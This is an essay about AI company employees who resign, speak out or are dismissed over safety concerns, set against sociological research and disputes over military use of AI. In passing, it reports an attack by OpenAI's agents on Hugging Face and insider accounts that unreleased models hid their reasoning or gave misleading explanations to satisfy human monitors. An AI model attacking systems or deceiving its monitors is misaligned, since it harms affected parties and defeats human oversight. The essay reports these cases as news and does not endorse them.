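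Jan Leike was more senior than Coxon when he left OpenAI in May 2024, and he complained just as bluntly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Altman replied on X that Leike was right that OpenAI had more to do. But the four current OpenAI employees who signed the right-to-warn letter a few weeks later did so anonymously. When Leike resigned, OpenAI had not yet withdrawn its threat to take equity from former staff who criticised it, so those who stayed had good reason to be careful.

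Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026. In a resignation letter with footnotes and a closing poem, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises", and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, at the company and in society. He did not name a decision that Anthropic had got wrong or ask his colleagues to do anything. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked the letter and raised the possibility that his stocks had just vested. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* took it more seriously, as a suggestion that the company had drifted from its founding principles.

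Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI in the same week and explained why in a New York Times essay about advertising. She feared that a company with so many private conversations and a growing need for advertising revenue would be tempted to manipulate its users. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported resignations at both companies within the week. The two departures did not prompt current staff to come forward the way Coxon's did seven months later.

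### Why September was different

Something besides Coxon's post may have moved everyone at once. In an example Granovetter borrowed from Max Weber, people on a street all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain, reacting to the rain and not to one another. Here the shared cause would be the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July. Nine people told the New York Times that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had gathered to discuss what to do, and that many had agreed companies were building AI too fast. Coxon himself said such incidents had increased his fears.

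The timing suggests that the attack was only part of the cause. Coxon's post came at least six weeks after the attack was disclosed, and Hubinger replied to Coxon by name within an hour and a half. The attack probably made many people more willing to speak out, while the post prompted these statements that evening. Hubinger, Marks and Kirsch also spoke before Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, so the essay did not prompt them.

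The joint staff statement of July may have made it easier for people to speak out in September. It let more than 1,300 people see one another's names, and in that respect it resembles the poll in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment. Anyone who signed it already had some public record of concern and had seen that signing was safe. If signing did make speaking out easier, the people who spoke out in September should be more likely to have signed than colleagues in similar jobs who stayed silent. A researcher could check this by comparing the list of names with the public posts.

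Coxon's plain wording surely helped him reach a wide audience. Colleagues could also more easily endorse "people here think this could kill us" than Sharma's letter, which contained little that anyone could confirm. But Leike wrote plainly too, and Hitzig made a specific argument about a product. Plain wording may be necessary for this kind of response, but these cases suggest it isn't enough.

Of the explanations, support from senior colleagues best fits Granovetter's model. Someone deciding whether to speak would notice that the head of alignment science had just publicly agreed with Coxon, and would probably conclude that Anthropic was unlikely to punish a milder statement. Hubinger's reply came early enough to have helped the thread spread, but it can't explain why he himself spoke. He may have been ready to say it for months without having an occasion to.

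Coxon was also harder to dismiss than some of the others. He had worked on making models more capable, so nobody could say he was only defending a safety team's budget. He had given up equity to leave. He criticised two rival companies, which made it harder for either to present his complaint as a problem at the other.

Comparing Coxon with Sharma is more informative than comparing Coxon with Leike, because Coxon and Sharma worked for the same employer. But their resignations still differ in date, wording, the job each held and what each gave up, as well as in what had happened that summer. There are too few cases to separate these influences.

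The difference might be mostly luck. Granovetter imagined crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large population with equal numbers of people at every threshold from 0 to 99. In about 37% of such crowds, nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody riots. In another 14%, one person riots but nobody has a threshold of 1, so nobody follows. About half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, although all come from the same population. If each of the four resignations had the same one-in-four chance of bringing out colleagues, there would be a 42% chance that exactly one did so.

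News coverage may exaggerate the contrast as well. After millions of people read Coxon's post, reporters went looking for other worried researchers. Someone who had posted the same thing in February might have got no attention. By the end of the week, public concern also came from more than staff statements. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how attention to AI risk surged after the post and grew further when chief executives called for a slowdown.

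The September case is good evidence that a resignation can prompt colleagues to speak out, at least if they are senior and already share the view of the person resigning. It is much weaker evidence about which feature of Coxon's resignation mattered, and no evidence about whether the next resignation will have the same effect.

### What a survey of staff would add

An anonymous survey could distinguish between explanations that can't be told apart from public statements alone. Researchers would ask staff how dangerous they think their company's conduct is, how many of their colleagues they believe agree, whether they expect punishment for saying so, and how many colleagues would have to speak out before they would. The same people would answer every few months, and again soon after any prominent resignation.

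If Kuran's account is right, private opinions should barely change after a resignation, while estimates of how many colleagues agree should rise sharply. If the person who left persuaded people, private opinions should change as well. If staff were reacting to an incident such as the Hugging Face attack, the change should appear before the resignation. If staff became more willing to speak but their other answers stayed the same, that would suggest they feared their employer less or were angrier.

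It is too late to collect a baseline for September 2026. Staff could still say what they remember thinking in August, but their memories would be unreliable after such a dramatic month. A survey that started now would provide a baseline for the next case. An outside body would have to run it, because staff who fear their employer would not trust the employer to keep their answers anonymous.

Even a good survey might predict poorly, because people do not always know what they would do. Granovetter describes a test by David Dozier, who had data on when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to work out how women's thresholds depended on their circumstances, then predicted adoption in the other five. The threshold model did far better than standard methods when those circumstances explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but worse when they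 explained less.

Publishing the survey results could also change what staff do. If 70% of a company's researchers privately wanted longer testing but each thought only 30% did, they would all learn of their mistake at once, much as the students in San Diego did from the poll. If the results instead showed that most staff were content, the few who had been considering speaking out might decide against it.

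## When punishment and secrecy entrench a practice

When someone speaks out, colleagues see what happens to that person afterwards. If the employer punishes the critic or responds by telling staff less, the norm of silence may end up stronger than before. Open defiance entrenches a practice if it leaves that practice harder to change than it would have been had nobody protested, which is worse than changing nothing. Clear examples are hard to find because nobody can observe what would have happened without the protest.

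### What onlookers learn from a punishment

In *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), the French sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that punishment does little to reform offenders or deter imitators. He thought it mainly affected law-abiding people. A crime makes them doubt that the community still stands by the rule, and the punishment reassures them that it does.

Kai Erikson, an American sociologist, applied this idea to seventeenth-century Massachusetts in *Wayward Puritans* (1966). He studied three crises: the dispute over Anne Hutchinson's religious teaching in the 1630s, the persecution of the Quakers, and the Salem witch trials of 1692. He thought the colonists were unsure during these crises what their community stood for, and learned its limits by seeing whom the magistrates punished.

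AI company staff may learn the limits in a similar way. A policy on "sensitive information" may not tell an engineer whether she can discuss a safety test with an outside researcher. If the company dismisses a colleague who had such a discussion, she will probably conclude that she can't, even if the company dismissed the colleague for another reason. If the company gives no reason, she may imagine a stricter rule than the real one.

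Onlookers do not always side with the authorities, though. Massachusetts hanged four Quakers in Boston between 1659 and 1661, but others kept coming, and Charles II then ordered the colony to stop the executions.

### Enforcing a norm one privately rejects

Colleagues also punish dissent, and some of them may secretly agree with the dissenter. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) suggested that people who follow a rule only to be accepted worry that others will see through them, so they criticise those who break it in order to look sincere. The researchers called this false enforcement.

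In the first experiment, 52 students each tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine. Wines A and B were identical, and wine C contained vinegar. Each student first saw ratings from four other tasters, all simulated by a computer. These tasters praised A and rated B even lower than the vinegary C. After the student rated the wines, a fifth simulated taster disagreed with the other four by giving A and B the same rating. The students then graded the other tasters' skill. Half of them believed these grades were anonymous, and the other half believed everyone would see them.

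Of the 51 students whose data survived a computer crash, 27 rated B below A. Some of them may have sincerely preferred A, since 11 others rated B above A without pressure to do so. The comparison between public and anonymous grades is more informative, because the researchers randomly assigned students to grade one way or the other. Students who had gone along with the group graded the dissenter below the conformists in public, but above them anonymously. Those who had not gone along favoured the dissenter in both conditions.

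In the second experiment, 76 students evaluated a deliberately meaningless passage by the physicist Alan Sokal, attributed to an invented Harvard professor. Students who rated it privately gave it an average of 1.56, on a scale where an A counts as 4. Those who rated it publicly, after four simulated readers had praised it, gave it an average of 2.73. Again, students who had praised the text graded its lone critic lower than its admirers when others could see their grades, but graded them about the same in private. A third experiment found that enforcing a norm makes people look like genuine believers.

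These students were earning $8 or course credit, and nobody's career was at stake. The effect also seems to depend on some doubt about the facts. Students in a small pilot study refused to go along when the simulated tasters praised the vinegary wine. The danger of an AI model is usually much less obvious than the taste of vinegar, so staff could go along with a safety claim they half doubt. But Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017), in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, point to accounts of audiences who suspect an enforcer's motives. An employee who loudly denounces a leaker may just look as if they have something to hide.

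Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) had earlier simulated how such behaviour could spread. In their model, *The Emperor's Dilemma*, a few fanatics support a norm that the vast majority oppose, and each person decides whether to comply with it and whether to enforce it. Support for the norm cannot build on itself if everyone is connected to everyone else, but if people see only their immediate neighbours, the norm can take hold in one place and then spread. Adding ties between distant people makes this less likely, and, surprisingly, adding more fanatics does too.

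False enforcement at an AI company would mean staff publicly condemning a dismissed colleague while privately sharing that colleague's concerns. If real workplaces behave like the model, this is more likely when a company splits its staff into small groups that cannot discuss their work with each other, and less likely when group chats include several teams or companies. So far, press reports on AI companies have described staff as frightened rather than as taking part in false enforcement.

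### Warnings that no disaster follows

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a different route to entrenchment in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals, called O-rings, to hold in hot gas. Engineers first found heat damage to a seal after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and kept flying. When later flights landed safely despite damaged seals, the engineers widened the range of damage they considered acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

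The day before *Challenger*'s launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against launching in the cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, the company's managers withdrew the advice, and the seven astronauts died the next day. Vaughan thought the managers had followed their organisation's usual procedures under pressure to keep to a schedule, rather than knowingly gambled with lives. She thought years of safe landings had made damage to the boosters seem normal.

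Safe landings are evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose the engineers were unsure whether the risk of disaster was 1 in 25 per flight or 1 in 100. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle mission, after 24 safe flights. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 38% if the risk is 1 in 25 and 79% if it is 1 in 100, so those flights should only have doubled the odds in favour of the lower risk.

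Public warnings about AI can have a similar effect. Leike and Sharma issued warnings when they resigned, their former employers kept releasing models, and no catastrophe followed. This could reasonably make a manager a little less worried, but the manager's worry could easily fall much further than the evidence justifies.

OpenAI staff also gave warnings more like the *Challenger* engineers' advice. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which twenty House Democrats recounted this, citing the New York Times. The reply suggests the schedule pressure that Vaughan described, but it does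 not show that earlier false alarms had made the executives less concerned.

### Telling staff and evaluators less

A manager who fears leaks can also tell fewer people. Suppose one employee in 100 would object to a plan. If 200 people see it, the chance that nobody objects is about 13%. If only 20 see it, the chance rises to about 82%, even if the manager doesn't pick the 20 for their loyalty. Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's divisions can unintentionally hide a danger from people who would recognise it.

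AI companies already withhold some information because it might leak. Anthropic told staff to share information with METR except for certain categories it thought especially likely to leak, including model architectures (the models' internal designs). METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share from a pilot project there, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Hindustan Times reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. Both restrictions may be sensible, because rivals and hostile states want the same information. But a model's architecture partly determines whether people can follow its reasoning, so an evaluator who knows nothing about the architecture may miss one of the main risks.

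### When punishment backfires

Punishment can also strengthen the cause it was meant to suppress. Hess and Martin (2006) argued in *Repression, backfire, and the theory of transformative events* that for this to happen, an audience must see the punishment as unjust, and word of it must reach enough people that the authorities have to take their outrage into account.

In India in 1930, police with steel-tipped clubs beat followers of Gandhi who were marching on a saltworks and did not fight back. An American reporter described the scene, and the beatings won the independence movement wider support. In a case without violence, the American authorities arrested John Richardson in 1972, a doctor who treated cancer patients with a substance called laetrile, and the movement for alternative cancer treatments grew enormously. Later trials found that laetrile didn't work, so outrage at a punishment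 is a poor guide to whether the punished person was right.

Hess and Martin also listed five ways authorities try to limit outrage: covering up the event, discrediting the target, reinterpreting what happened, obtaining support from experts or official inquiries, and intimidating or bribing those involved. In *Theory and backfire*, Martin found the same methods in cases ranging from massacres to dismissals, including the denigration of a whistleblower. But an employer with a good reason to dismiss someone would also cite misconduct and an investigation, so these methods don't prove a punishment was unjust.

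Hess and Martin chose their main cases because punishment had backfired in them, so those cases cannot show how often punishment backfires. They also cite research finding that legal and institutional measures reduced protest, while violence intensified it. Dismissal for breaking a company policy is an institutional measure, so this research suggests that it will usually suppress dissent. Other work they cite found that repression may reduce protest at first and increase it later.

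### Timnit Gebru and Google

Google's removal of Timnit Gebru in December 2020 met both of Hess and Martin's conditions. Gebru co-led the company's Ethical AI team and had written a paper with colleagues on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from their training data. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked for an explanation and said she would arrange to leave if she did not receive one. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation immediately. Gebru said that Google had fired her.

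Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,000 outside supporters signed a protest letter. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, soon apologised for the distrust the episode had caused and promised a review, but did not say the company had been wrong to part with Timnit Gebru. Google finished the review in February 2021 but did not publish its findings. It announced new procedures for sensitive departures and more staff for employee retention, and said it would tie senior executives' pay to diversity goals.

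On the day it announced these changes, Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru. It accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

The paper came out in March 2021 and became one of the best-known in its field, so if Google hoped to keep it from attracting attention, it failed. Reuters reported that Google would also change how it reviewed research before publication, which was close to Gebru's complaint. But most of the concessions concerned personnel, and none required Google to build or release language models differently.

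Platformer describes Google's case as a variant of a pattern in the technology industry. A company sets up an idealistic team, loses interest in it and gradually cuts its funding. Some of its members then speak out, and the company breaks up the team while announcing that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Google kept its ethics team and appointed a new executive to oversee it, but the two women who had led it were gone. The staff protest shows that employees had become more willing to speak out, at least for a time, but the people best placed to challenge Google's research had lost their jobs.

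### Leopold Aschenbrenner and OpenAI

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, but outsiders could not tell what information, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, and Izmailov had worked on it before moving to other research.

That June, Aschenbrenner denied leaking and said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal. He had warned colleagues in 2023 that the Chinese authorities might get hold of OpenAI's technology. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that OpenAI had reprimanded him for sharing a security memo with board members and had cited the memo when it dismissed him. OpenAI denied that his warnings had led to his dismissal. In *OpenAI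 #8*, Mowshowitz noted that the details came from Aschenbrenner.

For about two months, then, the public had little information by which to judge Aschenbrenner's dismissal, and it could hardly meet either condition for backfire. The current OpenAI employees who signed the right-to-warn letter in the week he told his story did so anonymously because they feared retaliation, Kokotajlo said in a passage quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024). Aschenbrenner's dismissal may have added to that fear, but so may OpenAI's recent threat to former staff's equity.

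The practice he criticised seems to have lasted. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, cites five people who said that some employees had complained about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some employees left meetings with leaders believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, according to one source. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security.

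If these sources are right, Aschenbrenner's warning failed for about three years, but competition is enough to explain that. Nothing suggests his dismissal made security worse. The sources complained that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. Restricting that access would make OpenAI safer from spies, but fewer employees would be able to notice a dangerous project and object.

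### The dismissals of October 2026

In September 2026, the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang were among the OpenAI staff who spoke most freely. Balesni posted on 10 September that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so, The Standard reported. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October.

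Several facts seem undisputed. On 1 September, the technology news site The Information published an article about a technique that made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but its reasoning less transparent. OpenAI began a leak inquiry. Its security staff asked the three and others to attend meetings, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help study the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

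The two sides' explanations appear in Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), and in the report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | A pattern of misconduct that broke clear rules on sensitive information | They put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests |
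| Contact with outsiders | Did not link the dismissals to communication with METR | Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR; Balesni says it told him he talked too much to outside safety groups |
| Use of Signal | Not approved, but not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
| Leaks | Suspected them of leaking; says they mishandled sensitive information | They never gave confidential information to anyone outside; Greenblatt also denies being The Information's source |
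| An executive's email account, which Wang could open | No problem with the access itself | Wang says OpenAI gave this as the reason; she had asked it to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

The accounts of METR may conflict less than they seem. Korbak also said OpenAI had told him he dealt with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". OpenAI may have objected to his use of Signal but not to the contact itself. According to Financial Express, the researchers replied in their letter to OpenAI's board that the company had been making up its policies for an unprecedented investigation as it went along. If so, an employee could have broken a rule that hardly existed when they sent the messages.

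The timing and the researchers' outspokenness make retaliation plausible. But hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed the July statement on pacing AI development, and the company did not dismiss them all. An honest but clumsy leak inquiry could also have led to the firings. Balesni himself said that part of him hoped the cause was a badly run investigation "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

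By late October, OpenAI had not publicly described the alleged violations in any detail. In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and set a deadline of 13 November. The signatories were in the House minority and could not force OpenAI to answer.

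News of the dismissals spread, but whether people saw them as unjust depended on whom they believed. The commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) pointed out that two days earlier, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord in which companies agreed to work with independent evaluators. This made OpenAI harder to believe. OpenAI responded to the outcry by restating that commitment, and it signed agreements with outside assessors in November. The dismissals may therefore have increased outside pressure on OpenAI while making its staff more cautious. The company also lost three dissenters, just as it would have if they had resigned.

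### Whether other staff went quiet

Korbak said he was hearing from former colleagues who were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worried that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Both have an interest in claiming that staff are afraid, and the claim is hard to check because frightened employees are unlikely to confirm it under their own names. OpenAI has also reportedly used an internal tool to trace leaks. Employees who know about the tool will probably be more careful, even if it rarely identifies anyone.

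But insiders kept talking to reporters. On 24 November, Axios published a report based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, they said that some unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) described a split between rank-and-file researchers and executives over the pace of development.

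Two dozen sources are a lot for one article, and good evidence that the dismissals did not silence everyone. They are weaker evidence about OpenAI in particular, because it is unclear from published summaries how many of the sources worked there, and people "familiar with" discussions may include former employees.

Staff had spoken under their own names in September, while the November sources were anonymous. Fear after the dismissals could explain the difference, but so could the subject matter. Most of the named staff gave opinions about the danger of AI, whereas the anonymous sources described unreleased models, which confidentiality agreements normally cover. People who reveal such details would probably have hidden their names in any month. AIWI's collection also suggests that anonymous disclosure was already more common than named disclosure before the dismissals. A fairer test would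 count critical posts by named OpenAI staff before and after 1 October, and compare the change with that at Anthropic over the same weeks.

Moving to anonymous disclosure would still have drawbacks. When Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon, colleagues could see who he was and whether Anthropic punished him. They can't get that reassurance from an anonymous source. A worried employee can learn from a count of more than two dozen sources that many others are worried too, much as with the poll in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment. But she can't learn whether any of them sit near her or would support her if she spoke.

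Anonymous sources are also of limited use to lawmakers. Representative Greg Casar, who had led the House Democrats' letter, responded to the Axios report by saying the public deserved to hear directly from these employees. The companies could answer the report in general terms. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back releases even if doing so hurt the company, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

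### What seems to decide between erosion and entrenchment

Three episodes are too few to establish when punishment weakens a norm of silence and when it entrenches one. The episodes and the older research suggest some conditions, but these are all inferences.

If someone is punished for breaking a rule that staff understood and accepted, staff probably learn little about dissent from it. An unexplained punishment is more chilling because staff have to guess what the rule was, and cautious people will avoid anything close to it. OpenAI could reduce fear among its staff, without admitting fault, by publishing clear rules on how they may talk to evaluators. Korbak has asked for such rules.

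It also seems to matter whether staff can see one another's reactions. Thousands of Google employees signed the same letter about Gebru, whereas Aschenbrenner's colleagues had almost no public facts to react to. If a company responds to a leak by dividing its staff into smaller groups, each employee will find it harder to learn how many others object. The practice is then more likely to become entrenched, even if nobody changes their mind about it.

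Outside support may help when staff are too frightened to act. The king could stop Boston's magistrates, and an evaluator with real access can ask questions that employees no longer dare to ask. Visible harm probably helps too, since OpenAI's large security effort came only after the attack on Hugging Face, despite years of complaints.

A company may keep the disputed practice even after its staff speak out. Google had little to lose by changing its personnel procedures, and it did so while continuing to develop language models. Executives have much more to lose from delaying a model, so they may not do it even after a punishment backfires badly.

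If these inferences are right, the October dismissals probably made OpenAI staff less willing to criticise the company by name, but not much less worried. The outside assessors now working there could help check this by recording how many employees they ask to interview, how many refuse, and how many will talk only without a colleague or manager present. Common refusals at OpenAI and rare ones at Anthropic would be much better evidence of a chilling effect than anything public so far.

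## Military use of AI: staff protest and company limits, 2018 to 2026

A company can reverse a concession to its staff once the protest is over, and the longest record of this is Google's military work. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It withdrew the promise in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

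### How a norm spreads

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how states come to accept a new standard of conduct, such as letting women vote or sparing medics in war. In the first stage, emergence, campaigners persuade a few states to adopt the standard. If enough join, the second stage, a cascade, begins. Other states follow quickly, even without pressure at home, because they want to belong, look legitimate and think well of themselves. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the standard for granted and stop arguing about it.

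Campaigners for women's suffrage needed 82 years, from 1848 to 1930, to persuade twenty states, about a third of those that existed by then. Some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink thought such a cascade rarely starts before about a third of states have adopted a norm. Many new norms never get that far. They also thought some states matter more than others, as when a ban on land mines needed the support of countries that made them.

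A norm usually has to be institutionalised first, which means writing it into rules that define a violation and giving organisations a way to coordinate penalties. But a norm can exist even where states break it. When the United States explained why it still needed land mines in Korea, Finnemore and Sikkink took this as evidence that it recognised a norm against them.

The theory applies only loosely to companies. Few firms build leading AI models, so a third of them might be just two or three, and here the main customer can punish a firm for adopting the norm.

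### Project Maven and the 2018 pledge

Google was a partner in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. The New York Times reported in April 2018 that more than 3,100 Google employees had signed a letter against the work. About 4,000 eventually signed, and about a dozen people resigned. Google's managers resisted at first, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, but in June they told staff the company would not renew the contract.

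Google published its AI Principles the same month. In a section headed "Applications we will not pursue", the company ruled out weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Why I left Google DeepMind*).

The pledge seems to have been one reason Google withdrew in October 2018 from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. The company said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the certifications the contract required.

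In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the norm had emerged, since staff had campaigned for it and one important company had adopted it. But Google's withdrawal did not end Project Maven. Lovely notes that Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the work, and that the Pentagon later used Anthropic's AI in classified settings through Maven. To stop such work, companies willing to do it, such as Palantir, also had to adopt the norm.

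Google staff protested for a second time in 2018 after The Intercept revealed in August that the company was building Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would censor results. About 1,400 employees signed a letter asking for more information about the ethical consequences of their work. Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist, resigned over the project at the end of August. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended the project.

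There is no public sign that Google has revived Dragonfly, so this concession has lasted longer than the weapons pledge. But the American government was the customer for Maven, whereas the vice-president, Mike Pence, had publicly called on Google to end Dragonfly. The staff who opposed Dragonfly had powerful allies in Washington, and the project still has opponents there. Google also gave up a product it had not launched, in a market it had largely left years before.

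### Project Nimbus and the 2024 dismissals

In 2021, while its weapons pledge was still in force, Google signed another disputed contract, Project Nimbus. Under the deal, worth about $1.2 billion, Google and Amazon agreed to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI services. Google has maintained that the project was not meant for sensitive weapons or intelligence work.

The public evidence about military use is incomplete. According to HR NEWS, Time obtained an unsigned draft contract in which Google billed Israel's defence ministry more than $1 million for consulting. Time found no evidence that anyone was using Google's cloud to select targets. But The Intercept published an email in which a Google lawyer warned before the bid that the company would have to accept a "non negotiable contract" and would have "almost no ability to sue" over permitted uses.

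Nimbus exposed a gap in the 2018 wording. A general cloud service has no single principal purpose, so Google could sell it to a government with an army without clearly breaking its promise about weapons. Large language models raise the same problem because they can summarise a legal brief or a list of targets.

On 16 April 2024 employees held sit-ins against Nimbus at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Google fired about 28 people that week and more in the following days. The campaign group No Tech for Apartheid puts the total at about 50. Google said everyone it dismissed had helped disrupt its buildings and that the protesters had made colleagues feel unsafe. Some of the dismissed workers replied that many of those fired had never entered the offices. They complained to the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American labour law, but nobody has publicly reported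 an outcome.

A month after the dismissals, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, around 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts and set up a new governance body. They argued that the contracts broke the AI Principles, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. Google took no decisive action. Less than a year later, it dropped the pledge, which had given staff a published standard to hold the company to.

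### The end of the pledge

On 4 February 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote a post announcing new AI principles without the bans on weapons and surveillance. Lovely quotes an exchange in which a journalist asked Hassabis whether he had compromised to keep pursuing artificial general intelligence. Hassabis said no, pointed to "much bigger geopolitical uncertainties", and said people could no longer take it for granted that democratic values would win out.

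The new principles still mention human oversight and international law. According to Turner, Google now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, objects that this is a promise to decide later, and that nobody can weigh the harms of uses they never hear about. But he also reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. If so, the company still turns down some military work, though outsiders cannot predict which.

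Even at Google, people had never come to take the norm for granted. Staff and managers disagreed about military work in 2018, and some staff still disagreed with one another about it in 2026. No one outside Google had gained the power to enforce the pledge, so the company could delete it by publishing a blog post.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic, whose Claude models the American military already used on classified networks, was the next company to set a limit. In January 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" of their products. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions. On 26 February its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would not support mass surveillance of Americans or, for the time being,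 fully autonomous weapons.

He argued that the law on surveillance had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of where people go, what they read online and whom they associate with, without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current AI was too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. He thought such weapons might eventually be needed for defence, and said the Pentagon had turned down an offer to work together on their reliability.

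Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, according to DW. But legal experts told Nolan that the government may lawfully buy data about Americans and analyse it with AI. If they are right, limiting the military to "any lawful use" would not have prevented everything Anthropic feared.

Anthropic's limits were much narrower than Google's 2018 pledge. Amodei supported foreign intelligence work and called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital. Turner points out that Amodei still did not know whether Claude had played any part in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. The refusal came from Anthropic's leaders, and there is no public evidence that a staff campaign forced it. It shows that a company can hold to a limit under heavy pressure, but it gives little evidence about whether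 staff can get a company to adopt one.

Staff at two of Anthropic's rivals, Google and OpenAI, tried to help it with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their own leaders to refuse the same two uses. The letter had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026). Early on, almost 400 of some 450 signatories worked at Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

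The signatories argued that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. If all three had refused, the Pentagon would have had far fewer suppliers to choose from. Bicchieri's conditional cooperators face the same problem, since they cooperate only if they expect enough others to do so.

### What OpenAI and Google did

OpenAI had said publicly that it shared Anthropic's limits, but it announced its own Pentagon agreement on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* said that the military could use the company's models for "all lawful purposes" but only through the cloud, with safety filters that OpenAI would run. OpenAI would not install the models on devices such as drones, where they might control weapons. The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect any proof that the contract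 contained real limits.

Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior member of staff resigned. By 3 March Altman had told staff in a memo that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and would add an explicit ban on domestic surveillance of Americans (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that day that the Pentagon had agreed to the change but that nobody had formally signed it.

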